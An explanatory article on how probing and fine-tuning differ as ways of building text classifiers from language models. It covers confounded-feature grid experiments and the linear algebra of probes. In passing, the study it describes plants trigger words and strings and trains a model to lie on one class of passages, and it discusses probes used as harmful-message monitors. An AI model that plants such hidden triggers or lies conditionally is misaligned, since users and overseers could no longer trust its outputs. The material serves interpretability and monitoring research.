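# Probing versus fine-tuning as ways of measuring what a language model uses to classify text

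## What it means for a language model to use a feature

Probing and fine-tuning are two ways of making a text classifier from a language model, the type of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In probing, a researcher leaves the model unchanged and trains a small separate classifier on the numbers the model computes while processing a text. In fine-tuning, the researcher trains the model itself further until it outputs the right label. People use both methods to build working classifiers, such as ones that flag harmful messages. They also use both to study the model, reasoning that a classifier built from a model must reveal something about it. However, the two methods can give conflicting results for the same model and texts.

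Suppose someone trains a classifier to separate computer code from ordinary prose. By accident, all of the code in the training set has Spanish comments and variable names, and all of the prose is in English. After training, the classifier labels every passage correctly, but it could have learned to detect either code or Spanish. Testing it on new passages from the same source would not show which, because the code would still contain Spanish and the prose would still be in English.

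Language (English or Spanish) and code (code or prose) are two *features*, or properties, of these texts. They are *confounded* in the training data, where every English text is prose and every Spanish text is code, so either one predicts the label. A grid experiment that includes Spanish prose and English code can show which feature the classifier follows. But "the model uses language" can mean several things, and the experiment tests only some of them.

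### From text to label

A language model splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of *layers*, each of which updates every vector using the token itself and the tokens before it. An *activation* is the vector that a model computes for one token at one layer. Activations depend on context, so the vector for "bank" differs between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) contrasts this with older word-embedding models, which assigned each word a single fixed vector.

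From the last layer's activation at a given position, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a *logit*, and converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. The difference between two logits is the *log-odds* of one token over the other:

log( P(X) / P(Y) ) = logit(X) − logit(Y)

Log-odds calculated with natural logarithms are measured in *nats*. Zero nats means even odds, and each added nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so 2 nats is roughly 7 to 1 and 5 nats is roughly 150 to 1. Log-odds show differences that are hard to see in probabilities. For example, the probabilities 0.99 and 0.9999 look nearly the same but are more than 4 nats apart.

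A *linear probe* takes an activation *h* and computes a weighted sum of its numbers, *w·h + b*, which serves as the log-odds of one label over the other. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* to make the correct labels as probable as possible, while the model's own weights stay fixed. If an activation has 2,000 numbers, the probe has 2,001 adjustable values. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) uses a typical procedure, fitting the probe on 70 per cent of the labelled examples, scoring it on the other 30 per cent, and averaging over five random seeds. The researcher must also choose which activation to feed the probe, commonly the average over all tokens of the passage or the activation at one particular token.

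Fine-tuning trains the model itself to classify text, without a separate classifier. The researcher places the passage in a prompt that offers two arbitrary labels, X and Y, and ends with "Answer:". The last token of that prompt is the *decision token*, because the model produces its answer from the activation there. For each training passage, the researcher computes the loss, −log P(correct label), calculates how a small change in each weight would affect it, and adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. After many steps, the model outputs the right letter. Researchers can also measure the log-odds between two answers at the decision token of an unmodified model. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured a model's answer on factual statements as logit(True) − logit(False) at the final token of the prompt.

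### Encoded, extractable, used

Belinkov (2021), in the critical review *Probing Classifiers*, observed that researchers drew conclusions about the "quality", "readability" or "usability" of representations, often without defining these terms. Three definitions are enough to distinguish the claims. A feature is *encoded* in the activations if some classifier, however complicated, can recover it from them. The less data or training a classifier needs to recover the feature, the more *extractable* it is. A model or classifier *uses* a feature if changing the feature, or its internal representation, changes the decision.

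Encoding is a weak property. The raw text already encodes its own language perfectly, and no activation can contain more information about the text than the text does. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes decoded significant information even from untrained networks with random weights. Extractability is more informative, and it can be measured. One measure Belinkov describes, from Voita and Titov, is the length of the message needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A shorter message means the feature is more extractable.

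A feature can be encoded without being extractable, at least by a linear probe. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a toy task that supplies a clean example: given two strings, decide whether they begin with the same letter, *a* or *b*. Imagine a network that stores the first letter of each string as one coordinate, +1 for *a* and −1 for *b*. "Same letter" then corresponds to the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and "different letter" to (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A linear probe with weights *w₁* and *w₂* would have to satisfy

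- *w₁ + w₂ + b* > 0 and *−w₁ − w₂ + b* > 0, which add up to *b* > 0;
- *w₁ − w₂ + b* < 0 and *−w₁ + w₂ + b* < 0, which add up to *b* < 0.

No *b* does both, so more training data won't help. A small non-linear network can solve the problem easily by checking whether the two signs match. Extractability therefore always depends on the kind of classifier, and *DirectProbe* (2021) warns that linear probes may mischaracterise any representation that needs a non-linear boundary.

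In their main experiment, Ravichander and colleagues tested whether a probe could extract a feature that the task did not require. They trained sentence encoders, older networks that turn a sentence into one vector, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences from the encoders' vectors with up to about 83 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Its accuracy was no higher for encoders trained on mixed tenses. Much of this accuracy came from the ready-made word vectors with which the encoders started. With random starting vectors it dropped to between 61 and 63 per cent, again with hardly any difference between the two kinds of training data. The researchers also inserted the letter *c* at random into half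 of the strings in the toy task, and a probe could detect it well above chance even though it carried no information about the answer.

This is good evidence that networks retain information that doesn't help with their task. It doesn't quite establish non-use in the sense defined above. If tense never varied in an encoder's training data, relying on tense would not have helped with the task, but the encoder's answers might still change if someone changed the tense. To rule that out, one has to change the tense and check whether the answers change.

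Use does not always imply the other two properties, because a model could use a feature that a linear probe fails to decode. The model's later layers are not linear, so they could act on something like the same-letter feature, which a linear probe misses. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* roughly treats decodability as necessary but not sufficient for a causal role, which is too strong if "decodable" means decodable by a linear probe. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) hints that models do use features that linear probes decode poorly. A linear classifier identified the input token very well from early-layer activations and less well from later ones, while sensitivity to word identity appeared to persist. This evidence is only suggestive, but a failed linear probe is still a poor reason to conclude that a model ignores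 a feature.

### Three systems

Use is always use by something, and there are three candidates in play. One is the untouched model answering a prompt. Another is the frozen model with a new linear readout attached, which is what probing produces. The third is the new model that comes out of fine-tuning. If θ stands for the original weights and θ′ for the weights after fine-tuning, the three compute the probability of label X for a passage *x* as follows, with σ the function that turns log-odds into a probability:

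- untouched model: P(X | prompt containing *x*; θ)
- probe: σ(*w·h*(*x*; θ) + *b*)
- fine-tuned model: P(X | prompt containing *x*; θ′)

A probe and the model it is trained on are different functions, and they can give different outputs. *What do your logits know?* (2026) collects evidence that activations contain more information than the model's next-token predictions reveal. For example, probes have recovered the correct answer in cases where the model hallucinated. In such cases, the probe uses information that the model's own answer does not reflect.

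Probes and fine-tuned models also score very differently on some tasks. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained small language models from scratch and tested them on questions about who did what to whom in a sentence. Each answer was a span of words from the sentence, scored from 0 to 100 by its overlap with the correct span. At the largest model size, the fine-tuned model scored 65.8, the frozen model with a linear readout scored 44.7, and an untrained network with the same readout scored 26.1. The frozen model also had trainable input vectors for the tokens, which gave it a slight advantage over an ordinary probe. The gap between the frozen and fine-tuned models grew with model size, from about 8 points to about 21.

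Those scores measure how well each system does a task. When features are confounded, both systems do the task perfectly but can use different features to do it. Suppose a probe and a fine-tuned model have both learned to separate Spanish code from English prose, and are then given Spanish prose. With invented numbers, the probe might classify by language and group it with the Spanish code at 4 nats, while the fine-tuned model classifies by whether the text is code or prose and groups it with the English prose at 3 nats. Neither is wrong, because the training data fit both rules, so something other than the data must have determined which rule each system learned.

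When several rules fit the data equally well, which one a method learns depends on its *inductive bias*. Probing and fine-tuning have different inductive biases. A probe can only reweight the activations it receives, so the rule it learns depends on how those activations already represent the features. Fine-tuning can change every step between the passage and the answer, including which tokens of the passage influence the decision token. The findings that the probe follows language and that the fine-tuned model follows code therefore contradict each other only if both are taken as claims about the same model.

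Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, distinguish between learning to extract a feature and acquiring a bias towards using it. They trained versions of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on between one million and one billion words. They then fine-tuned each version on sentences in which a grammatical feature, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", always coincided with a superficial one, such as whether "the" comes before "a". Versions with little pretraining could learn the grammatical feature when it was the only one available. When both features were available, they used the superficial one. Only the standard RoBERTa, pretrained on about 30 billion words, favoured the grammatical feature with some regularity.

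### An objection to each method

The standard objection to probing is that information a probe can decode may play no part in what the model outputs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) place the heyday of probing between 2016 and 2019, when researchers catalogued much of what activations contain, and they urge caution about drawing conclusions from the presence of information alone. Belinkov attributes the difficulty to training the probe separately from the model, which means the probe's accuracy is measured without reference to the model's own task. In the running example, a linear probe can often decode the language of a text from a model's activations, but *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) points out that such an easily decoded feature may have no active role in the output.

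Tiwari and colleagues found a case where the mismatch was large. They applied a probe for whether a statement is true to the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split the activations into thousands of components. Of the 100 components most closely aligned with the probe's weights, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive, though chance would produce less than one. Because sensitivity is only an estimate of use, the researchers then intervened on the activations directly.

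Defenders of probing have tried to answer the objection by keeping probes simple. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) repeats their reasoning that a complex probe risks finding features the network does not use. Another safeguard is the control task, which assigns random labels to words so that a probe can succeed only by memorising them. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that this exposes probes that reach high accuracy by memorising word identities. If a probe scores 90 per cent on the real labels and 85 on the random ones (invented figures again), the 90 means little. Both safeguards are sensible precautions against mistaking what the probe has learned for what the model encodes, but neither answers the objection, because a simple probe that has memorised nothing can still find information that the model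 does not use.

The objection applies only to inferences from the probe to the untouched model. Someone who deploys a probe as a monitor needs to know what the *probe* responds to. If it responds to Spanish when it should respond to code, it will misfire on Spanish prose whether or not the underlying model uses the difference.

Fine-tuning faces the matching objection that it changes what it is supposed to measure. Griffiths and Musolesi compared activations before and after fine-tuning with a similarity index that equals 1 when the two sets have the same geometry. The index fell to between 0.25 and 0.49 in the deeper layers. They ask whether fine-tuning created the information about semantic roles or whether it was already there. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, saw a similar pattern in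 three older models, with larger changes in the higher layers. Probe accuracy changed substantially for some features after fine-tuning, which may mean that fine-tuning adds or removes linguistic knowledge. But fine-tuning rarely improved probe accuracy by more than a better way of pooling the original activations did, so some of the knowledge it seems to add may already have been there.

If a fine-tuned classifier follows code, the original model may not have used code for anything. But fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, and these affect which features the classifier follows. Warstadt and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on the same ambiguous sentences preferred different features depending on how much pretraining they had received. A fine-tuned classifier's behavior is therefore evidence of which features the original model readily comes to rely on when further training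 rewards any rule that fits the data. It does not establish whether the original model relies on those features when it answers a prompt without fine-tuning.

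## How to find out which of two features a classifier follows

To find out which of two confounded features a classifier has learned, researchers collect passages for all four combinations of the two features, train on two of the combinations and test on the other two.

### The two-by-two grid

For language and code, the four combinations form a grid:

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Spanish** | Training, label X | Test: language predicts X, code predicts Y |
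| **English** | Test: language predicts Y, code predicts X | Training, label Y |

The classifier trains only on Spanish code, labeled X, and English prose, labeled Y. The other two combinations, Spanish prose and English code, are *conflict cells*, because the two features predict opposite labels there. A classifier that labels Spanish prose X is following language, and one that labels it Y is following whether the text is code.

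Counting the answers would show which feature wins but not by how much. A more informative measure is the log-odds of the label that language predicts over the label that code predicts, averaged over the two conflict cells. This average is the *margin* of language over code:

margin = ½ × [ log( P(X) / P(Y) ) on Spanish prose + log( P(Y) / P(X) ) on English code ]

A positive margin means the classifier follows language, and a negative margin means it follows code. In an invented example, a classifier that favours X by 5 nats on Spanish prose and Y by 3 nats on English code has a margin of 4 nats for language, or odds of about 55 to 1.

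The test needs both conflict cells, Spanish prose and English code, because a classifier may lean towards one label whatever the text. Suppose it favours X by an extra 2 nats on every passage. This raises the score for language by 2 nats on Spanish prose, where language predicts X, and lowers it by 2 nats on English code, where language predicts Y, so the average of the two doesn't change. A researcher who tested only on Spanish prose could mistake a classifier that always answers X for one that follows language.

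A margin near zero is harder to interpret. The classifier may give the two features equal weight, or it may answer X every time. It may also have learned a rule that combines the features, such as "X only if the text is both Spanish and code". That rule fits the training data perfectly and gives Y in both conflict cells, so the two scores cancel. Testing the classifier on new passages from the *training* cells helps tell these cases apart. A classifier that learned the combined rule labels them correctly, while one that always answers X gets half of them wrong.

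Averaging can also hide that the classifier follows different features in the two cells. If it favours language by 9 nats in one cell and code by 1 nat in the other, the margin is 4 nats for language, the same as in the example above. Averaging probabilities instead would put language at about 63 per cent, a weaker preference. Anyone who reports a margin should therefore also look at each cell separately.

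Researchers can also swap the cells, training on English code and Spanish prose and using the other two as conflict cells. If a classifier is simply biased toward language over code, it should follow language in both versions.

Other designs measure different things. For example, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* evaluates networks by retraining their last layer on held-out data in which the correlation is broken. This measures how much information about the intended feature one can still decode from the network. In the grid experiment, the training data never break the correlation, so the result shows which feature the classifier adopts when the data favour neither.

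### Thirty-seven features in one small model

A 2026 study applied the grid to hundreds of pairs of features. It came partly out of a system for having language models run experiments, built at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. A human devised the experiments and wrote up the results, and AI systems did most of the work in between. The write-up appeared on the forum LessWrong and was not peer reviewed.

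The researchers used Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with about 1.7 billion weights, and gave it no chat formatting. After each passage, the prompt asked for one of two categories, X or Y. They built three classifiers for each set of training data:

- **A fine-tuned classifier.** The researchers trained all of the model's weights on the prompt, with the loss computed only on the label.
- **A mean-pooled probe.** This linear probe reads the original model's activations, averaged over all tokens of the passage. It receives the passage alone, without the question.
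- **A decision-token probe.** This linear probe reads the original model's activation at the decision token of the full prompt.

The mean-pooled probe therefore differs from the fine-tuned classifier in two ways. Training the probe doesn't change the model's weights, and the probe takes its input from the passage, whereas the fine-tuned classifier takes its input from the end of a question about the passage. The decision-token probe differs from the fine-tuned classifier only in the first way, so comparing all three helps separate the effects of the two differences.

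The features ranged from single planted words to the honesty of a whole passage. Language models sorted them into five groups:

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Surface and mechanical | 4 | contains source code; dense with exact numbers |
| Style and voice | 11 | Spanish or English; confident or hedged; formal or casual |
| Discourse and structure | 6 | tells a story or explains a topic; argues a thesis or describes neutrally |
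| Content and behavior | 7 | makes a false claim; gives harmful advice; agrees with a user's mistake |
| Triggers | 9 | one planted word ("walnut"); a random string; all capitals; leetspeak, which swaps letters for digits |

Thirty-seven features make 666 pairs. The researchers could build a valid grid with all four combinations for 663 of these pairs. They trained on both diagonals of each grid, which gave 1,326 contests.

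Each passage was based on a topic, such as how diet influences mood. Both classes used the same pool of topics, so the label could not be inferred from the topic. For code and prose, every topic concerned programming, such as checking whether a string is a palindrome. For medical and non-medical text, each topic had two versions, such as reopening a blocked artery and reopening a clogged drain. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote a passage on the topic with the required value of each feature. A short program added features like leetspeak and the planted strings. Claude Sonnet 4.6, another Anthropic model, used the definition of each feature to judge the two separately and check that the passage had the required values.

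The researchers matched the length of passages in the conflict cells but not in the training cells. Spanish code could therefore be longer on average than English prose during training, which would make length a third feature that predicts the label. Because the conflict passages are matched, a classifier that had learned only length would treat the two conflict cells alike, and its scores would cancel to a margin of about zero. Reliance on length could still shrink the margin between the two features under study.

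In the running example, the model fine-tuned on Spanish code and English prose sorted the conflict cells by language, although the person training it might well have wanted a code detector.

### From margins to strengths

A list of 663 margins is hard to use, and it gives no prediction for a pair that nobody has tested. The researchers therefore tried to summarise it with a single number per feature, which they call *feature strength*. If *s*(A) is the strength of feature A, the claim is that

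margin of A over B ≈ *s*(A) − *s*(B)

Feature strengths resemble the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. Only differences matter, so adding 10 to every strength would not change the predictions. Each classification method needs its own set of strengths, because a feature can be strong for a probe and weak for fine-tuning.

The margins will rarely agree exactly, so the researchers chose the strengths by *least squares*, which minimizes the sum of the squared prediction errors. Suppose feature A beats feature B by 6 nats, B beats C by 3 and A beats C by 10. No three strengths can reproduce all these margins, because the first two imply that A should beat C by 9.

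When every feature has met every other one, the least-squares solution is simple. Add up a feature's margins, counting defeats as negative, and divide by the number of features:

- *s*(A) = (6 + 10) / 3 = 5.33
- *s*(B) = (−6 + 3) / 3 = −1
- *s*(C) = (−3 − 10) / 3 = −4.33

These values add up to zero, a convenient choice of starting point. The differences between them give the predictions:

| Contest | Measured margin | Predicted margin | Residual |
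|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 6 | 6.33 | −0.33 |
| B over C | 3 | 3.33 | −0.33 |
| A over C | 10 | 9.67 | +0.33 |

The *residual* is the measured margin minus the predicted one. The measurements were inconsistent by 1 nat in total, and least squares spreads that inconsistency evenly over the three contests. Large residuals would mean that the outcome depends on which features are paired, as in rock-paper-scissors, and that no single number per feature can describe it.

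### How well one number per feature predicts

A fit with many adjustable numbers can look good by accident. This one has only 36 free numbers (one of the 37 strengths is arbitrary) for 663 pairs, so it could easily have fitted poorly. The researchers also tested it by leaving out one pair, fitting the strengths to all the others and predicting the missing pair's margin. They repeated this for every pair. In the invented tournament, leaving out A against C would give a predicted margin of 9 nats, compared with a measured margin of 10.

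| | Fine-tuning | Probing |
|---|---|---|
| Fit on left-out pairs | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Winner predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| A beats C, given that A beats B and B beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |

If the figures in the first row are R², the usual measure for such a fit, the strengths account for about three quarters of the variation in margins for fine-tuning and 85 per cent for probing. The last row measures transitivity, which fails when three features form a cycle, each beating one of the others and losing to the other. If coin tosses decided the winners, a quarter of all triples would form cycles, since two of the eight possible outcomes of three contests are cycles. In the study, cycles were very rare.

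This is good evidence that one number per feature captures most of what happens in these contests. But when the researchers left out a pair, both of its features still appeared in dozens of other contests, so the test shows that a feature's past results predict its next one. Measuring the strength of a 38th feature would require new contests, because the test provides no way to work it out from the feature's description.

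The relationship also curves slightly at large differences, especially for the probe, so the margins are not exactly differences between strengths. The method explains little about how the two conflict cells differ. The median gap between their scores was 1.3 nats and the mean was 1.8, and the researchers could not predict from the strengths which cell would show the winning feature more decisively.

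Chance is a further source of error in fine-tuning. When two features were about equally strong, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which one the model followed. About 40 per cent of the fine-tuning runs on these closely matched pairs produced a model that gave almost every passage the same label and followed neither feature. Averaged over the two conflict cells, such a model would have a margin close to zero, as would a model that followed both features equally. A fixed strength for each feature cannot predict results that vary between runs, so part of the gap between 0.74 and 0.85 may be noise.

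It is also better not to compare the size of a probe's margins with a fine-tuned model's. The study's probes were strongly *regularised*, meaning their training penalised large weights, and a heavier penalty shrinks a probe's log-odds. A probe with a margin of 4 nats therefore does not necessarily have a weaker preference than a fine-tuned model with a margin of 8 nats. It is safer to compare how the two methods order the features, although these orders agree only in part.

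### Other explanations for the ranking

The strengths might reflect some incidental property of the passages, so the researchers tested how well several such properties could each predict the winner of a contest on their own. Length scored 0.53, and topic and paragraph layout each scored 0.50, where guessing would score 0.5. None of these properties can explain a ranking that predicts more than nine winners in ten.

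A *bag-of-words* predictor, which looks only at which words occur, not their order, did better, scoring about 0.67. The researchers attribute this to features like language and code, whose two values naturally come with different words. That seems reasonable, since a passage is Spanish largely because of its vocabulary, and removing that vocabulary would remove the feature. Still, the result suggests that a feature has an advantage when it changes many of the words, and a score of 0.67 leaves most of the ranking's predictive success unexplained.

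The form of the question could also affect the result, since a model might have odd associations with the letters X and Y, for instance. The winners stayed largely the same when the researchers used M and N or "yes" and "no" as labels, when they let the model answer in its own words, and when they replaced the label with a numerical output. They also repeated 100 of the contests in a chat format, with the passage and question as a user's message, and the winner was the same in 91. Most of the disagreements involved near-ties or the random string, which gave erratic results.

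To test whether the ranking applies only to labels, the researchers then trained the model to behave differently on the two classes, for example to be cheerful on one and gloomy on the other, or to tell the truth on one and lie on the other. In every pair with a clear difference in strength, the new behavior followed the same feature as the classifier had. It did so on roughly nine passages in ten, judging by the study's agreement score of +0.80 on a scale from −1 to +1. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, scored +0.80, compared with +0.81 for ordinary fine-tuning. These results make it less likely that the ranking depends on asking the model for a single letter, but they come from an earlier set of 21 features and leave out close contests, where agreement would be hardest to achieve.

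### Other models and more than two features

To test whether the strengths were specific to Qwen3-1.7B, the researchers repeated 100 contests on four other models. They compared the rankings with *Spearman correlation*, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Model | Probe ranking | Fine-tuning ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.98–0.99 | 0.92 |
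| OLMo-2-7B | 0.98–0.99 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98–0.99 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.98–0.99 | 0.82 |

The probe rankings were almost identical, even though Llama has a different tokenizer, OLMo was pretrained on different text and the largest Qwen model is 19 times the size of the original. The features that dominate a probe therefore seem to depend little on the model. The fine-tuning rankings agreed less closely. Agreement was lowest for the largest model, which belongs to the same family as the original, so size may matter more than training text. This is a guess, because there were only four models and the confidence intervals were wide.

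The post's overview lists the comparison across models among those that used the earlier 21 features, but its detailed results describe 100 pairs that cover all 37. The 16 later features include triggers and safety-related behaviors, on which probing and fine-tuning disagree most, so leaving them out might make the figures too optimistic, particularly for fine-tuning. Even with all 37 features, 100 pairs would give each feature only five or six contests on average, compared with about 36 in the main experiment.

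The researchers also tested six features at once in a *one-hot* design, where each class contains exactly one of the features. Probing and fine-tuning agreed less than they had on pairs, and how much they agreed depended on which layer's activations the probe read. The researchers concluded that the ranking from pairs does not carry over to several features in any simple way.

This is a serious limitation in practice because there are seldom only two confounded features. If someone collects harmful messages from one website and harmless ones from another, the two sets may differ in length, tone, spelling, topic and formatting at once. Feature strengths would predict which of any two differences the classifier follows when the sets differ only in those two, but they may not predict how it uses all of them together.

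### How far to trust the study

The grid is a sound design because it directly tests what a classifier does when two features disagree, and the calculation is simple enough to check by hand. The doubts are about the passages, the training conditions and how the researchers carried out the work.

All of the passages are synthetic, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly all of them, so a feature's measured strength depends partly on how that model expresses it. It depends even more on how the feature is defined. A passage in leetspeak has altered spelling throughout and a passage of questions must consist mostly of questions, but a passage counts as deceptive if it contains one clearly false claim. When leetspeak beats deception, a feature that changes nearly every word is beating one that may occupy a single sentence. The researchers tried stronger versions of the losing features, and these did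 not overturn decisive results. Even so, the strengths describe features as defined and written in this study, and "deception" in real conversations could rank differently.

The two features are also perfectly confounded in the training data. Real data sets usually contain some exceptions (Spanish prose or English code), and even a few of these are evidence for one rule over the other. Feature strength describes what a classifier does without such evidence, so it is probably a better guide to data with very few exceptions than to data with many.

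The author rates the rigour of the work as slightly below that of a midway progress report from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They read the AI systems' write-ups to see whether the experiments made sense, ran an automated reviewer and spot-checked that the released code reproduced the main numbers, but nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one of the conclusions is wrong, and around 80 per cent likely that the overall story is correct.

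They worry most about the process that generated the passages, which they only spot-checked. Errors there would affect some features more than others. A program that converts text to capitals will rarely fail, whereas a language model may soften harmful advice or write a "false" claim that is arguably true. If the second model let such passages through, the feature would appear in the training data less consistently than its rival and look weaker than it is. The study ranks lying, harmfulness and sycophancy among the weakest features, and they are also the hardest to write and check. To confirm that part of the ranking, one could start by having people label a sample of those passages.

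## What a linear probe on averaged activations follows

When two features are confounded, a linear probe on averaged activations tends to follow the one that shifts the average more. For a simple kind of probe, this follows from algebra, and the same algebra explains why one strength value per feature can predict most of the probe's margins.

### The geometry of the grid

Take the passages in one cell of the grid, such as Spanish code, average each passage's activations over its tokens, and then average over the passages. Doing this for all four cells gives four points. Suppose that switching from English to Spanish shifts the average by the same vector in code as in prose, and that switching from prose to code shifts it by the same vector in both languages. With *m* as the centre of the four points, *a* as half the language shift and *b* as half the code shift, the points are:

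- Spanish code: *m + a + b*
- Spanish prose: *m + a − b*
- English code: *m − a + b*
- English prose: *m − a − b*

They form the corners of a parallelogram whose sides are 2*a* and 2*b*.

The simplest linear classifier gives a new passage the label of whichever training class has the nearer mean. Suppose it trains on Spanish code (X) and English prose (Y). A typical passage of Spanish prose differs from the Spanish code only in the code feature, so it lies 2|*b*| from the mean of X. It differs from the English prose only in language, so it lies 2|*a*| from the mean of Y. If language causes the larger shift, the passage is nearer to the mean of X and gets the label X. English code gets the label Y for the same reason, so the classifier follows language in both conflict cells.

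A linear probe can express this rule as a weighted sum. Its weights are the difference between the class means, *w* = 2(*a + b*), and its score is the dot product of *w* with the passage's position relative to *m*. For Spanish prose, that position is *a − b*:

2(*a + b*)·(*a − b*) = 2(|*a*|² − *a·b* + *b·a* − |*b*|²) = 2(|*a*|² − |*b*|²)

The cross terms cancel. English code gets the negative of this score, which favours Y, the label that language predicts there. The margin of language over code is therefore the difference between two numbers, one for each feature. The grid study found the same form by fitting strengths to its margins, and here *s*(A) is proportional to |*a*|².

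The lengths are squared because a larger language shift both gives the probe more weight in the direction of language and moves Spanish passages further in that direction. Doubling a feature's shift therefore quadruples the feature's strength.

For a numerical example, let *a* = (3, 0) and *b* = (1, 2). Then |*a*|² = 9 and |*b*|² = 5, which predicts a score of 2 × (9 − 5) = 8. The dot products give the same answer whichever diagonal the probe trains on:

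| Training classes | Weights | Conflict passage | Score for language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish code and English prose | (8, 4) | Spanish prose, at (2, −2) | 16 − 8 = 8 |
| Spanish prose and English code | (4, −4) | Spanish code, at (4, 2) | 16 − 8 = 8 |

The training classes are farther apart in one version than in the other because the shifts *a* and *b* point partly the same way. Typical training passages score ±40 on one diagonal and ±16 on the other. But the conflict score depends only on the lengths of the parallelogram's sides, which are the same whichever corners the training data comes from. Reversing the correlation should therefore not change which feature such a probe follows. The grid study supports this, since almost all the cases in which reversal changed the feature followed involved fine-tuned classifiers.

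### Where the assumptions matter

The derivation assumes that the effects of the two features add up. They may not. Spanish code usually keeps its English keywords, for instance, so a change of language probably alters fewer words in code than in prose. One can represent this by adding a vector *c* to the two diagonal cells and subtracting it from the other two. The probe's score for language then becomes

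- 2(|*a*|² − |*b*|²) − 4(*a + b*)·*c* on Spanish prose, and
- 2(|*a*|² − |*b*|²) + 4(*a + b*)·*c* on English code.

The extra term makes the probe more decisive in one conflict cell than in the other, but it cancels when the two cells are averaged, so the average margin within one grid doesn't depend on additivity. Comparisons across grids do depend on it, because if language shifts the averaged activations by one amount when paired with code and by another when paired with hedging, no single value of |*a*|² describes the shift.

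A second assumption is that the probe's weights point along the difference between the class means. This holds approximately for a strongly regularised logistic probe. If training adds a penalty of (λ/2)|*w*|² to the average loss and λ is large, the weights stay close to zero and the probe gives every passage a probability near one half. Every training passage then has the same influence on the weights, and for two classes of equal size the solution is roughly

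*w* ≈ (mean of X − mean of Y) / 4λ

With a weaker penalty, the probe classifies the easy passages with high confidence, so they have little further influence on its direction and the hard passages increasingly determine it.

The derivation also treats all directions in activation space alike, as though passages with the same label varied equally in each. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, describe a family of directions that drops this assumption by degrees:

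*w* ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (mean of X − mean of Y)

Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much passages with the same label vary in each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. I is the identity matrix. For very large λ, the formula gives the difference of means. As λ shrinks, the formula puts less weight on directions in which passages of the same class vary widely. At λ = 0, if Σ has an inverse, it gives the Fisher discriminant, the direction that best separates the classes relative to their spread.

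Using the Fisher discriminant amounts to *whitening* the activations, or rescaling them until the spread is equal in all directions, and then taking the difference of means. The cross terms still cancel, and the margin becomes

2(*a*ᵀΣ⁻¹*a* − *b*ᵀΣ⁻¹*b*)

so the winner is now the feature whose shift is larger relative to the ordinary variation along it. This can reverse a result. In the example above, suppose that passages of the same class have a variance of 9 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, with the two varying independently. The language term falls from 9 to 9/9 = 1, while the code term becomes 1/9 + 4/1 ≈ 4.1. The whitened probe follows code with a score of about 6.2, although language still moves the average further. Between the two extremes, the winner changes at λ = 7.

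Many researchers divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before training, which is partial whitening, though they don't call it that. Rescaling matters because a few coordinates of a language model's activations take very large values and can dominate any distance or angle. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared the direction from safe to unsafe prompts in a base model with the same direction in a model trained from it. Without rescaling, the cosine between the two (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular) ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 in one model family, depending on which prompts were used.

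The derivation is least accurate for a weakly regularised probe. Activations have thousands of coordinates, so a few hundred training passages are usually linearly separable, and many different probes classify all of them correctly. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) explains that logistic regression on such data approaches the *maximum-margin* classifier as the penalty approaches zero. That classifier makes the gap between the classes as wide as possible, so only the passages closest to the boundary determine its direction.

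Suppose language moves most passages by 3 along one coordinate, up for Spanish and down for English, but moves one passage in ten by only 0.5. Code or prose moves every passage by 2 along another coordinate, up for code and down for prose. The difference of means is proportional to (2.75, 2), so a typical passage of Spanish prose at (3, −2) scores 8.25 − 4 = 4.25, and the probe follows language. The maximum-margin direction depends only on the passages that language moves by 0.5, so it is proportional to (0.5, 2). The same passage now scores 1.5 − 4 = −2.5, and the probe follows the difference between code and prose. Without strong regularisation, a probe can therefore follow the more reliable feature even if that feature's average shift is smaller.

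These directions can also differ widely in real activations. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) computed mean-difference, whitened and logistic directions at the last token of the prompt, and all three separated the classes cleanly. But the mean-difference direction had an average cosine across layers of 0.02 with the whitened direction and 0.07 with the logistic one. The whitened and logistic directions were closer, at 0.30. Probes this different could easily follow different features when the correlation in the training data no longer holds, though the comparison did not test this.

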